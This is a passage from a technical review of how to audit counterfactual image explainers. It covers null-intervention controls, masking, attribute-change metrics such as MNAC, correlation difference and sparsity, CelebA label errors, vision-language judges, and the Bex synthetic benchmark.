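Research on causal models has a similar test, called composition. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) defines it as the requirement that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else unchanged. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that researchers often measure composition as the reconstruction error after such a null intervention. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) also repeats the null intervention and measures the L1 distance per pixel, which can expose losses too small to notice after one pass.

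As a control for an autoencoder, the auditor encodes x and decodes it without moving its latent position, which gives a reconstruction x₀. The difference x₀ − x is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and x′ − x₀ is the change caused by the shift in latent space. The auditor should also run f on x₀, because a poor reconstruction can change the classifier's output before any edit.

Cohen and colleagues build this control into their maps. They generate a sequence of increasingly edited X-rays, subtract x₀ from each, and keep the largest absolute difference at every pixel. When the autoencoder's latent code was large, the maps showed spotty changes that did not clearly alter the condition. A smaller code let the edit control the size of the heart, but with too small a code, the image lost details such as ribs.

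A map made this way hides whatever the autoencoder itself changed, so the auditor should publish x₀ − x next to it.

A diffusion model adds random noise, so its control needs more care:

1. Save the noise level, the number of steps and all the random noise from the guided run. The seed alone may not be enough if the explainer retries or stops early, because the two runs can then draw different noise.
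2. Rerun the process on the same image with the classifier's weight set to zero. Keep the penalties for distance from the original, and any text prompt or second classifier.
3. If the explainer uses a mask computed from the classifier, reuse the mask from the guided run.
4. Make a difference map of the control image against x, with the same threshold, and run f on the control image.
5. Repeat both runs with several seeds.

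The last step matters because the noise influences which features appear. Farid and colleagues found that their explainer added or removed different features with different seeds, and they recommend generating several counterfactuals for each image.

Latent diffusion explainers need the autoencoder control as well as the unguided run. In *CLEAR*, Zeng and colleagues left out the final step that restores original pixels and measured a mean squared error of 0.011 outside the mask, which they attribute to the autoencoder. But those regions had also been partially noised and denoised, which may account for some of the error. Encoding and decoding the image without adding noise would show how much comes from the autoencoder alone.

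Changes that appear in both the guided run and the control can't be credited to the classifier without further evidence. Farid and colleagues used this reasoning when they found that DVCE's second classifier confounds its images. They removed the classifier under study, kept the second one, and got similar images. While DVCE edited 100 images, 97.73 per cent of the gradient pairs from the two classifiers were more than 60 degrees apart, so DVCE almost always had to rotate the guiding direction. They show the similarity between the images only through examples. Counting the pixels that changed in both runs would have made the case stronger.

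The control has a limit, which the equation for one guided denoising step makes clear. In the form that *MaskDiME* uses, it is

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) − Σ(x_t) · g_t + noise

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts, and g_t is the gradient of the loss. Removing the classifier's part of g_t changes the image after the first step. From then on, the model computes μ from a different image in each run. A push at the mouth can therefore lead the generator to draw the hair differently, even if the classifier never pushed on the hair. Subtracting the control from the guided run does not isolate the classifier's contribution, because the generator has reacted to that contribution all along the way.

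### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The original image is 256 by 256, or 65,536 pixels. The counterfactual image differs from it at 18,000 pixels (27.5 per cent), and the control image differs from it at 11,000 (16.8 per cent). The two images share 9,500 changed pixels.

| | Pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|
| Changed only under guidance | 8,500 | 13.0% |
| Changed in both runs | 9,500 | 14.5% |
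| Changed only in the control | 1,500 | 2.3% |

More than half of the pixels in the original difference map also changed without the classifier. If the two maps were unrelated, we would expect them to share only about 3,000 pixels (18,000 × 11,000 / 65,536), so the generator seems to alter the same areas each time.

The classifier may respond to these 8,500 pixels, but some of them may have changed only as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the image. To see how many pixels could differ by chance alone, the auditor can compare two controls with different seeds. If 5,000 pixels change in one control but not in the other, chance could account for many of the 8,500.

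The 9,500 common pixels may also include some that the classifier influenced. Suppose a corner of the mouth changes by 12 levels in the control and by 70 with guidance. With a threshold of 10, it counts as changed in both runs, although most of the change appeared only with guidance. A signed map of the guided image minus the control image would show the extra 58 levels.

### How explainers keep the edited area small

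Many explainers add an L1 penalty on pixel differences to the loss. It favours sparse edits because it pushes small differences towards zero as strongly as large ones, while a squared penalty pushes less as the difference shrinks. Jeanneret and colleagues saw this in ACE, where L1 gave more local edits and L2 gave broader ones. L1 can also make edits less likely to change the classifier's decision. When ACE edited images between zebra and sorrel horse, it succeeded in 47 per cent of cases with L1 and 81 per cent with L2.

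Masks directly restrict the area that can change. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) observes that without a mask, the content or style of unrelated parts of the image can change too. *MaskDiME* compares three ways of choosing the mask. A mask based on pixel differences had almost no effect, because the differences were spread over the image. A fixed mask could not adapt as the edit developed, and in one example it led to an abnormal change near the corner of the mouth. The third method, which *MaskDiME* uses, recomputes the mask at every step from the classifier's gradient.

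ACE uses RePaint to blend the edit into the photograph. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, designed it to fill in missing parts of images. At each denoising step, ACE combines two images with the same amount of noise:

combined image = m · (current edit) + (1 − m) · (noised original)

The mask m is 1 where changes are allowed and 0 elsewhere. The diffusion model then denoises the combination, so the new content has to fit its surroundings. RePaint can also add noise again and repeat a step to improve the fit. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* (2023) used RePaint on images of brain tissue, with this repetition set to five.

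Restoring the original pixels can make an edit look more precise than the search that produced it. During ACE's search, the classifier receives the whole filtered image, including any changes the filter made to the hair or the background. ACE restores those areas only after the search, so the final difference map doesn't show the filter's changes there.

Jeanneret and colleagues compared results with and without this restoration on CelebA faces. For the smile task, restoration improved the FID from 8.31 to 1.27 and barely changed the flip rate, which fell from 99.97 to 99.86 per cent. For age, the flip rate fell from 99.77 to 99.35 per cent. Few flips depended on the hidden changes, but the flip rate doesn't measure whether the classifier became less confident. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.94 before restoration and 0.58 after it. The image still counts as a flip, even though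 much of the classifier's confidence depended on changes that ACE removed.

An auditor should therefore ask for the image from before the restoration, make a difference map of it, and run f on both versions. A large drop in the target probability means that the mask has hidden something the classifier responded to. (Some methods restrict edits to one region on purpose, as a causal test, which the section on which part of the edit caused the decision to change covers.)

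*CLEAR* reduces this risk by restoring the original pixels before the classifier receives each intermediate image. When Zeng and colleagues turned this step off, the flip rate stayed at 99.6 per cent but the FID rose from 2.18 to 9.74. The error outside the mask was exactly zero in both versions because both pasted the original pixels back at the end. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that the pasting worked, not that the mask is valid.

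### Two tests of localisation

In *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, Carlyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much a mask contributes. Their explainer edits an image in an autoencoder's latent space for up to 25 steps and adds up the gradients from each step. It blurs and thresholds the sum to make a mask, called LAG (latent aggregated gradients), then runs a second edit inside that mask.

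They compared it with other setups on 100 images of zebras and sorrel horses. In the table, integrated gradients is an older saliency method, and latent integrated gradients is the same method applied in latent space. Similarity compares the two images' features in a separate network. COUT ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the classifier moves quickly towards the target class as pixels are inserted, starting with the most changed.

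| Edit made in | Mask | FID | Similarity | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | none | 82.7 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 99 |
| Pixels | integrated gradients | 26.8 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 95 |
| Latent space | none | 70.1 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 100 |
| Latent space | integrated gradients | 60.2 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 100 |
| Latent space | latent integrated gradients | 48.8 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 98 |
| Latent space | LAG | 48.6 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 99 |

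The masked pixel edits have the best FID and the highest similarity, but their COUT is close to zero. Carlyn and colleagues also saw artefacts in the pixel edits, many of which changed background pixels even with a mask. LAG has the best COUT, but it leads latent integrated gradients by only 0.01. Carlyn and colleagues also say these two masks are better at flipping the prediction, but the unmasked latent edits flipped more images than either.

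The second test, pixel flipping, removes pixels in the order of importance given by a saliency map and measures how the classifier's output changes. A lower score is better because removing important pixels should reduce the output quickly. On zebras and horses, LAG had the best score of nine methods, at 0.05 against 0.07 for the runner-up. On CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species, it came third with 48.09, behind two older methods with 41.61 and 45.95. Its advantage may therefore depend on the task. Pixel flipping tests only whether the mask covers pixels that the classifier uses, so a well-placed mask could still contain a misleading edit.

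### Edits that a difference map misrepresents

**A small change can alter the classifier's output.** A 30 by 12 pixel line of text covers 0.55 per cent of a 256 by 256 image, so an auditor who discards small patches as noise would miss it. The classifier may still depend on that text, as in the experiment with a planted copyright tag described in the section on the decision boundary. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021) notes that a small, carefully chosen perturbation can have an extremely large effect on a deep network's response. Small patches should therefore stay in the audit report, with an enlarged view of each.

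**A colour shift can stay below the threshold everywhere.** If an edit adds 8 levels of red to every pixel and τ is 10, the changed area is zero. The average signed difference in each channel still shows the shift, which is another reason to keep the signs. The explainer's settings may also suppress such edits. An L1 penalty adds up the changes across all pixels, so it heavily penalizes a change in lighting even if the classifier relies on lighting.

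**A moved object counts twice.** The map marks both the place the object left and the place where it arrived. An object of 40 by 40 pixels that moves 60 pixels sideways produces 3,200 changed pixels, twice its own area. If it moves only 10 pixels and has an even colour, the map shows two thin strips totalling 800 pixels, which a viewer might not recognise as movement. *OCTET* (2023), an explainer for driving scenes, found that moving a yellow car to the left could change a driving model's decision. For edits like this, the useful measurement is how far the object moved, which an auditor can estimate with optical flow, a method that matches points between two images. Cohen and colleagues used it to show what was changing in their sequences of X-rays.

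## Measuring which attributes changed

A difference map shows the position and size of a change but not which attribute changed. A dark patch on a chin could be a beard, a shadow or a smudge from the generator. To identify the changed attributes, auditors run an attribute predictor on the original and the counterfactual image and compare its outputs.

### From an image pair to a list of changes

For each attribute a, the predictor O gives a probability that the attribute is present. The change in that attribute is

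Δ_a = O_a(x′) − O_a(x)

Measures that count changes round each probability to yes or no, usually at 0.5, and record a change only when the answer differs. The illustrative numbers below are for a portrait that an explainer edited from "smiling" to "not smiling".

| Attribute | Original | Counterfactual | Change | Different answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.96 | 0.07 | −0.89 | yes |
| Mouth slightly open | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.67 | yes |
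| High cheekbones | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.09 | yes |
| Beard | 0.04 | 0.38 | +0.34 | no |
| Brown hair | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 | no |

The count of three includes the cheekbones, whose small change crossed 0.5, but leaves out the beard, whose change was almost four times as large and did not cross it. An auditor should therefore keep the probabilities as well as the yes-or-no answers.

### Choosing a predictor

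The attribute predictor needs to be independent of the classifier. If both learned from the same photographs, both may associate blond hair with make-up. An edit that only lightens the hair would then raise the predictor's make-up score, and the auditor would wrongly record a change in make-up.

Rodríguez and colleagues based their predictor on a face-recognition network trained on VGGFace2, a separate face dataset. They reasoned that the network was less likely to share the classifier's biases because it had been trained on a different task with about ten times as much data. But a face-recognition network can't identify beards or hats until someone trains it on attribute labels. Jeanneret and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on CelebA, the same dataset used to train the classifier they were explaining. Pretraining on other faces helps, but such a predictor still learns what each attribute means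 from CelebA's labels.

It's easy to overlook whether an attribute predictor is independent of the explainer. Some predictors take the explainer's latent code as input instead of pixels, so they can't detect anything the generator failed to encode.

A simple way to test the attribute predictor is to run it on real photographs that break a suspected correlation. In an audit of a smile classifier, the auditor can compare how often the predictor gets beards wrong on people who smile and people who don't, separately for those with and without beards. If the error rate depends on the smile, the predictor's output for beards may change whenever the explainer edits the mouth, even if the beard stays the same.

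### Counting changed attributes

The oldest of the three common measures is the mean number of attributes changed, or MNAC:

MNAC = (1/N) · Σ over images of (number of attributes whose answer differs between x and x′)

N is the number of successful flips. Rodríguez and colleagues used this average in 2021 to evaluate DiVE, reasoning that people can act more easily on an explanation that changes fewer attributes. They compared DiVE's explanations of a classifier for "young" with those of two older methods, Progressive Exaggeration and xGEM+.

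| Explainer | Attributes changed | Non-trivial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.12 |
| xGEM+ | 6.92 | 18.56 |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.51 |
| DiVE, most influential latent directions held fixed | 4.58 | 51.07 |

An explanation is "non-trivial" here if the classifier and the predictor disagree about the edited image, meaning that the edit changed the classifier's decision but not the person's apparent age. According to the paper's text, the last version of DiVE made the fewest changes, but in its table Progressive Exaggeration made the fewest, and that method almost never produced a non-trivial explanation. The second column also has a weakness, because an adversarial change would make the classifier and the predictor disagree too.

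Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiVE with DiME on the smile attribute. When they regenerated DiVE's images, only 44.6 per cent flipped the classifier's decision, so they let its search run for 100 steps, which raised the flip rate to 92 per cent. DiVE then changed an average of 4.63 attributes per image, against 3.72 for DiME.

A face can keep every attribute and still become a different person, so both papers also report face verification accuracy. This is the share of image pairs whose features in a face-recognition network have a cosine similarity above 0.5. DiME scored 98.3 per cent on smiles, and DiVE with the longer search scored 73.4 per cent.

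### Why a low count can be a bad sign

Jeanneret and colleagues describe two hypothetical explainers for a classifier that has learned several spurious correlations. One exposes all the correlations, and the other can edit only the main attribute. The second gets a lower count of changed attributes, even though it misses the correlations the auditor was trying to find.

This can happen even with exact solutions. Suppose a classifier scores each face as 2 × smile + 1 × beard, with both attributes on a continuous scale, and an edit has to lower the score by 5. The smallest edit by L2 distance lowers the smile by 2 and the beard by 1, in proportion to the classifier's weights. The smallest edit by L1 distance lowers the smile by 2.5 and leaves the beard unchanged. The L2 edit changes more attributes, but only it shows that the classifier uses beards. A faithful explainer for this classifier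 should change both attributes in at least some of its images.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained one smile classifier on a version of CelebA in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on data without that bias. They then used a perfectly accurate gender predictor to measure how often an edit towards "smiling" also changed the person's gender. With DiVE, this happened in 22 per cent of edits for the biased classifier and 10 per cent for the other. The figures were 29 and 13 per cent for xGEM+, and 12 and 7 per cent for Progressive Exaggeration.

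For comparison, they estimated each classifier's bias as the difference in its accuracy between men and women, which was 0.75 for the biased classifier and 0.04 for the other. All three explainers changed gender much less often than 75 per cent of the time, but a gap in accuracy need not match a share of edited images. Jeanneret and colleagues object that the test is too extreme to resemble real data, since it links only two attributes and links them completely.

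### Correlation difference

To replace the count, Jeanneret and colleagues proposed the correlation difference, or CD. Let q be the attribute that the edit targets. With yes-or-no answers written as 1 and 0, each attribute's change on an image is

δ_a(x) = O_a(x′) − O_a(x)

which is 1 if the attribute appeared, −1 if it disappeared and 0 otherwise. Over all successful flips, the auditor computes the Pearson correlation between δ_q and δ_a, written c′_qa. This is compared with c_qa, the correlation between the two attributes in CelebA's labels:

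CD = Σ over a of | c_qa − c′_qa |

A lower total is better. Suppose 50 edits add a smile and 50 remove one. Make-up appears with 10 of the added smiles and disappears with 10 of the removed ones. The correlation between the changes in smile and make-up is 0.2/√0.2, or about 0.45. If the label correlation were 0.30, make-up would add 0.15 to the total. The auditor needs edits in both directions, because otherwise δ_q hardly varies and the correlation becomes unstable or undefined.

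On CelebA's validation images, DiME had a CD of 2.30 and DiVE had 2.36. DiME's advantage was therefore about 3 per cent by CD, compared with 20 per cent by the count. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the count gave a misleading impression of DiME's superiority.

However, CD compares the edits with the dataset, and the classifier may have learned only some of the dataset's correlations. If a classifier responds only to the mouth, a faithful explainer changes only the mouth. Its c′_qa is then 0 for every attribute unrelated to the mouth, so each of these attributes adds its full label correlation to the score. A generator that adds make-up to smiling faces as often as the two occur together in its training photographs could get a lower, and therefore better, CD even though the classifier ignores make-up. A low CD is therefore evidence that the edits match the dataset's correlations, but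 it is informative about the classifier only if the classifier learned them too.

Published CD values are also hard to compare. Farid and colleagues define CD with predicted attribute probabilities and compare their correlations across the counterfactual images with those across the originals, so an adversarial change that leaves every attribute probability the same gets a perfect score of 0. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both describe CD as an average number of modified attributes. The second paper reports a CD of 1.99 for DiME on smiles, while DiME's designers reported 2.30.

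### Sparsity

The third measure uses the sizes of the changes:

sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

The average leaves out the largest entry. For changes of 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the largest is 2.0 and the other four average 0.2, so sparsity is 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.9. (A change of 2.0 is possible if the auditor uses the predictor's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities.)

| Changes | Sparsity |
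|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02, 0.004, 0.002, 0.002, 0 | 0.90 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2.0, 2.0 and 38 zeros | 0.97 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.00 |

The first two rows show that the size of the whole edit has no effect, so an almost invisible edit can score as well as a clear one. An edit that changes both smile and beard equally scores 0.75 on a list of five attributes and 0.97 on a list of forty. Two papers with different lists therefore can't compare their scores directly. The formula also ignores which attribute changed most. If the hair changed by 2.0 and the smile by 0.2, sparsity would still be high. (Published values for several explainers appear in the section on the decision boundary.)

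This measure has the same bias as the count. If we add three unchanged attributes to the list in the smile-and-beard calculation, the L2 edit scores 0.875 and the L1 edit scores a perfect 1.

### What CelebA's labels can support

Some of CelebA's 40 labels overlap by definition. "Goatee", "mustache", "sideburns", "5 o'clock shadow" and "no beard" all describe facial hair, so adding one beard can count as several changes. An auditor can avoid this by merging such labels before counting.

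CelebA also has no label for hair length, so a predictor trained on it can't register a haircut directly.

Other labels are matters of opinion. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. The two agreed on at least 95 per cent of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about high cheekbones on 512 images, about as often as coin tosses would, and agreed only slightly more often about pointy noses and oval faces. The disagreements in the published table add up to 7,081, or about seven per image. That is more than the average number of changes that DiVE or DiME made to a face.

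Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, with copies differing in brightness or other edits. The labels differ 9,490 times across these pairs, or 1.9 times per pair on average. A predictor that reproduced CelebA's labels perfectly would therefore register almost two attribute changes between copies of the same face.

Estimates of the error rate in CelebA's labels depend on the method. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimates that 85 per cent of the labels are correct. Its evaluators checked 50 positive and 50 negative images for each attribute, so the sample far overrepresents positive cases of rare attributes, and most of the errors were among the positives. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) used an algorithm to search part of CelebA and estimated that 15 per cent of images have label errors. If 15 per cent of individual labels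 were wrong, as *MAAD-Face* estimates, the average image would have six errors, so the two estimates can't both describe the full dataset.

These errors affect the attributes in the smile example. Wu and colleagues estimated that 39 per cent of the faces CelebA labels as bearded had no beard, and that 21 per cent of the mouths it labels as closed were slightly open. They corrected the mouth labels and retrained four networks. Networks trained on the old labels scored about 94 per cent on the old test labels but 85 to 86 per cent on the corrected ones. One network's average heat map centred on the mouth with the corrected labels but had no visible focus there with the old ones. A predictor can therefore score well on CelebA's own test and still detect open mouths poorly.

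Synthetic images with fully known attributes avoid these problems, and the next section covers them.

### Checking the predictor by hand

An attribute predictor can also fail on generated images even if it works well on photographs. Rodríguez and colleagues showed 20 people counterfactual images that had flipped the classifier, and asked whether the main attribute was present. They report a significant correlation between people's answers and the predictor's, with values in the supplement ranging from 0.17 to 0.37 depending on the explainer. Even at 0.37, the predictor's answers account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The test was hard, since half of the original photographs were chosen because the predictor's output for them was uncertain. Still, the study used the same predictor to determine which explanations counted as non-trivial.

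An auditor can measure the errors on the images under audit:

1. Draw a random sample of image pairs from the audit. Add some pairs of an original with its unguided control, and some with two copies of the same image.
2. Ask two people to label each image separately, without showing them the predictor's output or telling them which image is the original. Allow "can't tell" as an answer.
3. Let a third person settle disagreements, and drop any attribute on which the first two often disagree.
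4. For each remaining attribute, calculate the false-change rate e, which is the share of unchanged pairs where the predictor registers a change. Also calculate the missed-change rate m, which is the share of changed pairs where it registers none.

Even a small false-change rate, e, matters because the list of attributes is long. If e is 5 per cent and 40 attributes are unchanged, the predictor produces an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 false changes per image. If the errors are independent, only 13 per cent of images (0.95⁴⁰) have none. A rate of 5 per cent is realistic, since contradictions between duplicate faces in CelebA amount to 4.7 per cent of labels.

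Two false changes would make up more than half of DiME's average of 3.72. The predictor's error rate may also differ between explainers. If its false-change rate were 5 per cent on DiME's images and 7 per cent on DiVE's, which have a much worse realism score, false changes would account for about 0.8 of the published difference of 0.91 between the two explainers.

The hand labels also allow a correction. If the predictor registers a change of beard in a share r of all pairs, the estimated true share is

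p = (r − e) / (1 − e − m)

With r = 12 per cent, e = 5 per cent and m = 20 per cent, p is 0.07/0.75, or about 9 per cent. The correction needs a good estimate of e, which requires many unchanged pairs. Five false changes in 100 such pairs are compatible with a true value of e between about 2 and 11 per cent.

### Importance scores from latent codes

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use the size and direction of each change as an importance score. Their explainer starts at the photograph's latent code z and follows the classifier's gradient until the output reaches its target at z′. This produces a path of intermediate images, but the score compares only the two ends:

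φ_a = (g_a(x′) − g_a(x)) / (range of attribute a)

Here g_a is the predictor for attribute a. For yes-or-no attributes the range is 1, so the score equals Δ_a. To describe a classifier as a whole, the researchers average the scores over many images. They reverse the sign for images that the classifier first placed in the positive class, because otherwise edits in opposite directions would cancel out.

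One test used CelebA classifiers for youth, attractiveness and gender, with 100 edits for each classifier. Changes were measured against a list of 26 attributes, which merged the facial-hair labels and left out abstract ones such as "attractive". On average, edits towards "male" removed lipstick and make-up and added facial hair.

To save computing time, Goldwasser and Hooker trained the predictors on the explainer's own latent codes, fitting a logistic regression for each attribute to 10,000 images. Each predictor has a vector of weights w_a, and an edit from code z to z′ changes its log-odds by w_a · (z′ − z). The scores therefore depend on the explainer. Because the predictors work from the code z, they can't detect anything lost when the explainer encoded the photograph. The paper shows three photographs whose reconstructions altered the profile, the eyes and the hair.

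Goldwasser and Hooker judge the scores accurate from example images, but they also show an edit for the gender classifier that made a person's long hair short without affecting any score, because CelebA has no label for hair length. They suggest that "wavy hair" is among the top scores for gender because it is the nearest substitute for hair length.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of attributes. Qiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the images from their explainer, CECAS. They gave the model a set of originals and a set of counterfactuals, named the target attribute, and asked for scores from 1 to 10 on four criteria: validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. The final score is the average of the four.

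| Images | CECAS | ACE | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 8.24 | 8.14 | 7.49 |
| CelebA, age | 7.57 | 7.13 | 7.06 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 8.55 | 8.19 | 6.18 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 6.19 | 5.76 | 3.95 |
| Driving scenes | 7.77 | 7.86 | 4.07 |

CECAS also beat ACE on three pairs of ImageNet classes, which gave it the best score in seven of eight comparisons. Qiao and colleagues infer from these scores that CECAS's images are the easiest to interpret. They base this inference on the general reasoning abilities of such models, not on ratings from people.

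The sparsity question in the prompt is whether only "the necessary parts" changed. GPT-4o received no output from the classifier, so it could only judge what is necessary for a smile in general. If the classifier relied on beards, an edit that correctly revealed this would probably lose points. CECAS itself discourages such edits by penalising changes to features that its designers' causal model treats as spurious, even if the classifier uses them. When the designers strengthened this penalty, the flip rate fell. They take this as a sign that many earlier flips had depended on spurious shortcuts, which an auditor would want to know about.

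Evidence from related tasks suggests that each use of such a judge needs its own check against people. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of image generators, compared a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with human annotators on generated images. In four of five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In experiments with one annotator, agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. It was lowest for whether a reflection had disappeared, where the annotator labeled 44 of 85 images "yes" and the model labeled 16. In another experiment, human labels gave a statistically significant difference of 7.9 percentage points, but the model's labels gave a difference of 2.5 points, which was not significant.

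The results for text are worse. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three language models with people as judges of written counterfactual explanations. All three models' ratings correlated weakly or negatively with the human ratings.

For an audit, asking a vision-language model to list the differences within each image pair is safer than asking it for a score. A free list can include a change that CelebA's labels would miss, such as a haircut. The auditor can shuffle the order of the two images, mix in pairs of identical images to count invented differences, and compare the lists with the hand-labelled pairs.

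## Testing the explainer on images whose attributes are fully known

When a CelebA label is wrong, an auditor can blame the explainer for a change it didn't make. Computer-drawn images remove this risk because the experimenter sets every attribute. For example, if an explainer changes the font of a printed letter, the auditor can compare the font settings before and after without hand labels.

Velazquez and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea and released it as a software package called *Bex*. Their lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding* (Velázquez Dorta, 2023), describes the benchmark in detail and develops the group's objections to the metrics and datasets of earlier evaluations. Velázquez Dorta argues that older diversity scores are easy to inflate, because an explainer can repeat one real finding many times and add a different irrelevant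 change to each copy. He also points out that the CelebA dataset has no labels for lighting or contrast.

### A task with a planted shortcut

The benchmark's images come from a modified version of Synbols, a program that draws characters in black and white. Seven attributes describe each image completely: the character (one of 48), the font (one of 48), the background colour (one of two), the horizontal position, the vertical position, the rotation and the scale.

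Velázquez Dorta sorts attributes by their relation to the label. Causal attributes determine it, correlated ones tend to occur with it, and independent ones have no connection to it. For a dog classifier, a collar is correlated with the label and the photograph's brightness is independent.

In *Bex*, the causal attribute is the character. Each character has a number from 1 to 48, and the label is whether that number is odd or even. The font is the planted shortcut. Either 6 or 10 fonts are correlated with the label, at a level of 0.5 or 0.95, which gives four settings. (The code uses the term "correlated attributes" for these fonts, but they are values of a single attribute.) Velázquez Dorta also added 5 per cent noise to the character attribute to encourage the classifier to rely on the font.

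A classifier may not use a planted shortcut, but with images like these an auditor can check by exhaustive search, which no collection of photographs allows. The auditor can redraw one image in each of the other 47 fonts and run f on the results, which gives a complete list of the font changes that flip the classifier's output for that image. Even testing every combination of character, font and background at a fixed position, rotation and scale takes only 48 × 48 × 2 = 4,608 images.

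Velázquez Dorta trained one generator, g, to draw an image from its attributes, and every explainer in the benchmark uses it instead of its own. All of them therefore search the same latent space, which makes the comparison fairer but also removes some of the errors that an audit looks for. If an explainer's own generator ties two attributes together or reproduces images badly, the benchmark would not reveal it.

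An image does not always determine its label, even when its attributes are known. Suppose an odd character and an even character look identical in some font. The classifier has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Its accuracy would be zero on a test set containing only the character it gets wrong. Velázquez Dorta proposes the general result that if g draws the same image from two sets of attributes with different labels, every deterministic classifier has some distribution of test images on which it is always wrong. The benchmark therefore takes the correct label from the attributes, not from the image.

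### Which edits count

Let z be the attributes of the original image, z′ those of the counterfactual image, and h(z) the correct label. An edit first has to stay close to the original, within a radius r:

‖z − z′‖₁ ≤ r

It then counts as successful in either of two cases:

non-causal flip: f(g(z′)) ≠ f(g(z)) and h(z′) = h(z)

causal flip: f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) and h(z′) ≠ h(z)

As an illustration, take character 12 in font 3, which the classifier correctly labels "even".

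| Edit | Correct label | Classifier's label | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font 3 becomes font 7 | even | odd | yes, a non-causal flip |
| Character 12 becomes 13 | odd | odd | no, it is trivial |
| Character 12 becomes 15 | odd | even | yes, a causal flip |
| Character 12 becomes 14 | even | even | no, neither label changed |

An ordinary flip rate would count the first two edits. The benchmark discards the change from 12 to 13 because a classifier is correct to switch when the correct label switches. The change from 12 to 15 would fail the usual definition of a counterfactual, since f's decision stays the same, but the benchmark counts it because it exposes a character that f misclassifies.

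An explainer can return several edits for each image, and the final score is the number of successful edits left after removing near-duplicates:

S# = |SCE⊥(z)|

SCE is the set of successful edits, and the symbol ⊥ marks the reduced set. To find that set, the algorithm sorts the edits by L1 size and keeps the smallest. It then compares each remaining edit p with every edit q already kept, using the cosine of the angle between them:

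cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

A cosine near 0 means that the two edits change different things, and a cosine near −1 means that they go in opposite directions. In either case, both edits are kept. For example, if darker hair and lighter hair each change a classifier's decision, those are two useful findings.

Suppose one successful edit moves a single font coordinate by 1, and another makes the same move but also changes the rotation by 0.2. The cosine similarity between the two edits is 1/√1.04, or about 0.98, so the second edit adds nothing to the score. A successful edit that only rotates the character has a cosine similarity of 0 with the first edit and adds 1 to the score.

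The thesis says that a new edit must be orthogonal or opposite to all the edits already kept, but its pseudocode also accepts an edit that is opposite to just one of them. Once the set contains a change and its reverse, the pseudocode would therefore count further copies of either. Anyone who reimplements the score should check each new edit against the whole set.

### How the explainers scored

The benchmark includes six explainers. Latent-CF, the simplest, follows the classifier's gradient in latent space until the confidence in the target class passes a threshold. DiCE also uses gradients, but adds a diversity term to the usual loss to keep its counterfactuals far apart. xGEM is the same without the diversity term. The benchmark uses the version of DiVE that finds the most influential latent directions with Fisher information and holds them fixed.

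The other two do not use gradients. Growing Spheres looks for the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, then undoes the smallest parts of the change. StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, looks for the change that moves the classifier's output most. The benchmark runs only StylEx's attribute search because the latent space is already provided.

A seventh method, Informed Search, is the oracle baseline. It uses knowledge of how the data were made to change only the correlated attribute, the font, so its score gives an idea of what an explainer could reach. "Oracle" here refers to that knowledge, not to an attribute predictor. The table lists the average S# for each setting.

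| Explainer | 6 fonts, 0.5 | 6 fonts, 0.95 | 10 fonts, 0.5 | 10 fonts, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.63 |
| DiCE | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| xGEM | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| StylEx | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| DiVE | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Latent-CF | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Averaged over the four settings, DiCE (1.17) and xGEM (1.16) score highest among the explainers, at about two-fifths of the oracle baseline's 2.88. Latent-CF's average is below 1, so for some images it found no explanation that counted. Velázquez Dorta observes that Latent-CF changes all the attributes slightly, which makes its edits resemble adversarial attacks. He concludes that explainers rarely find more than one useful explanation per image, and that the field may have improved little in recent years.

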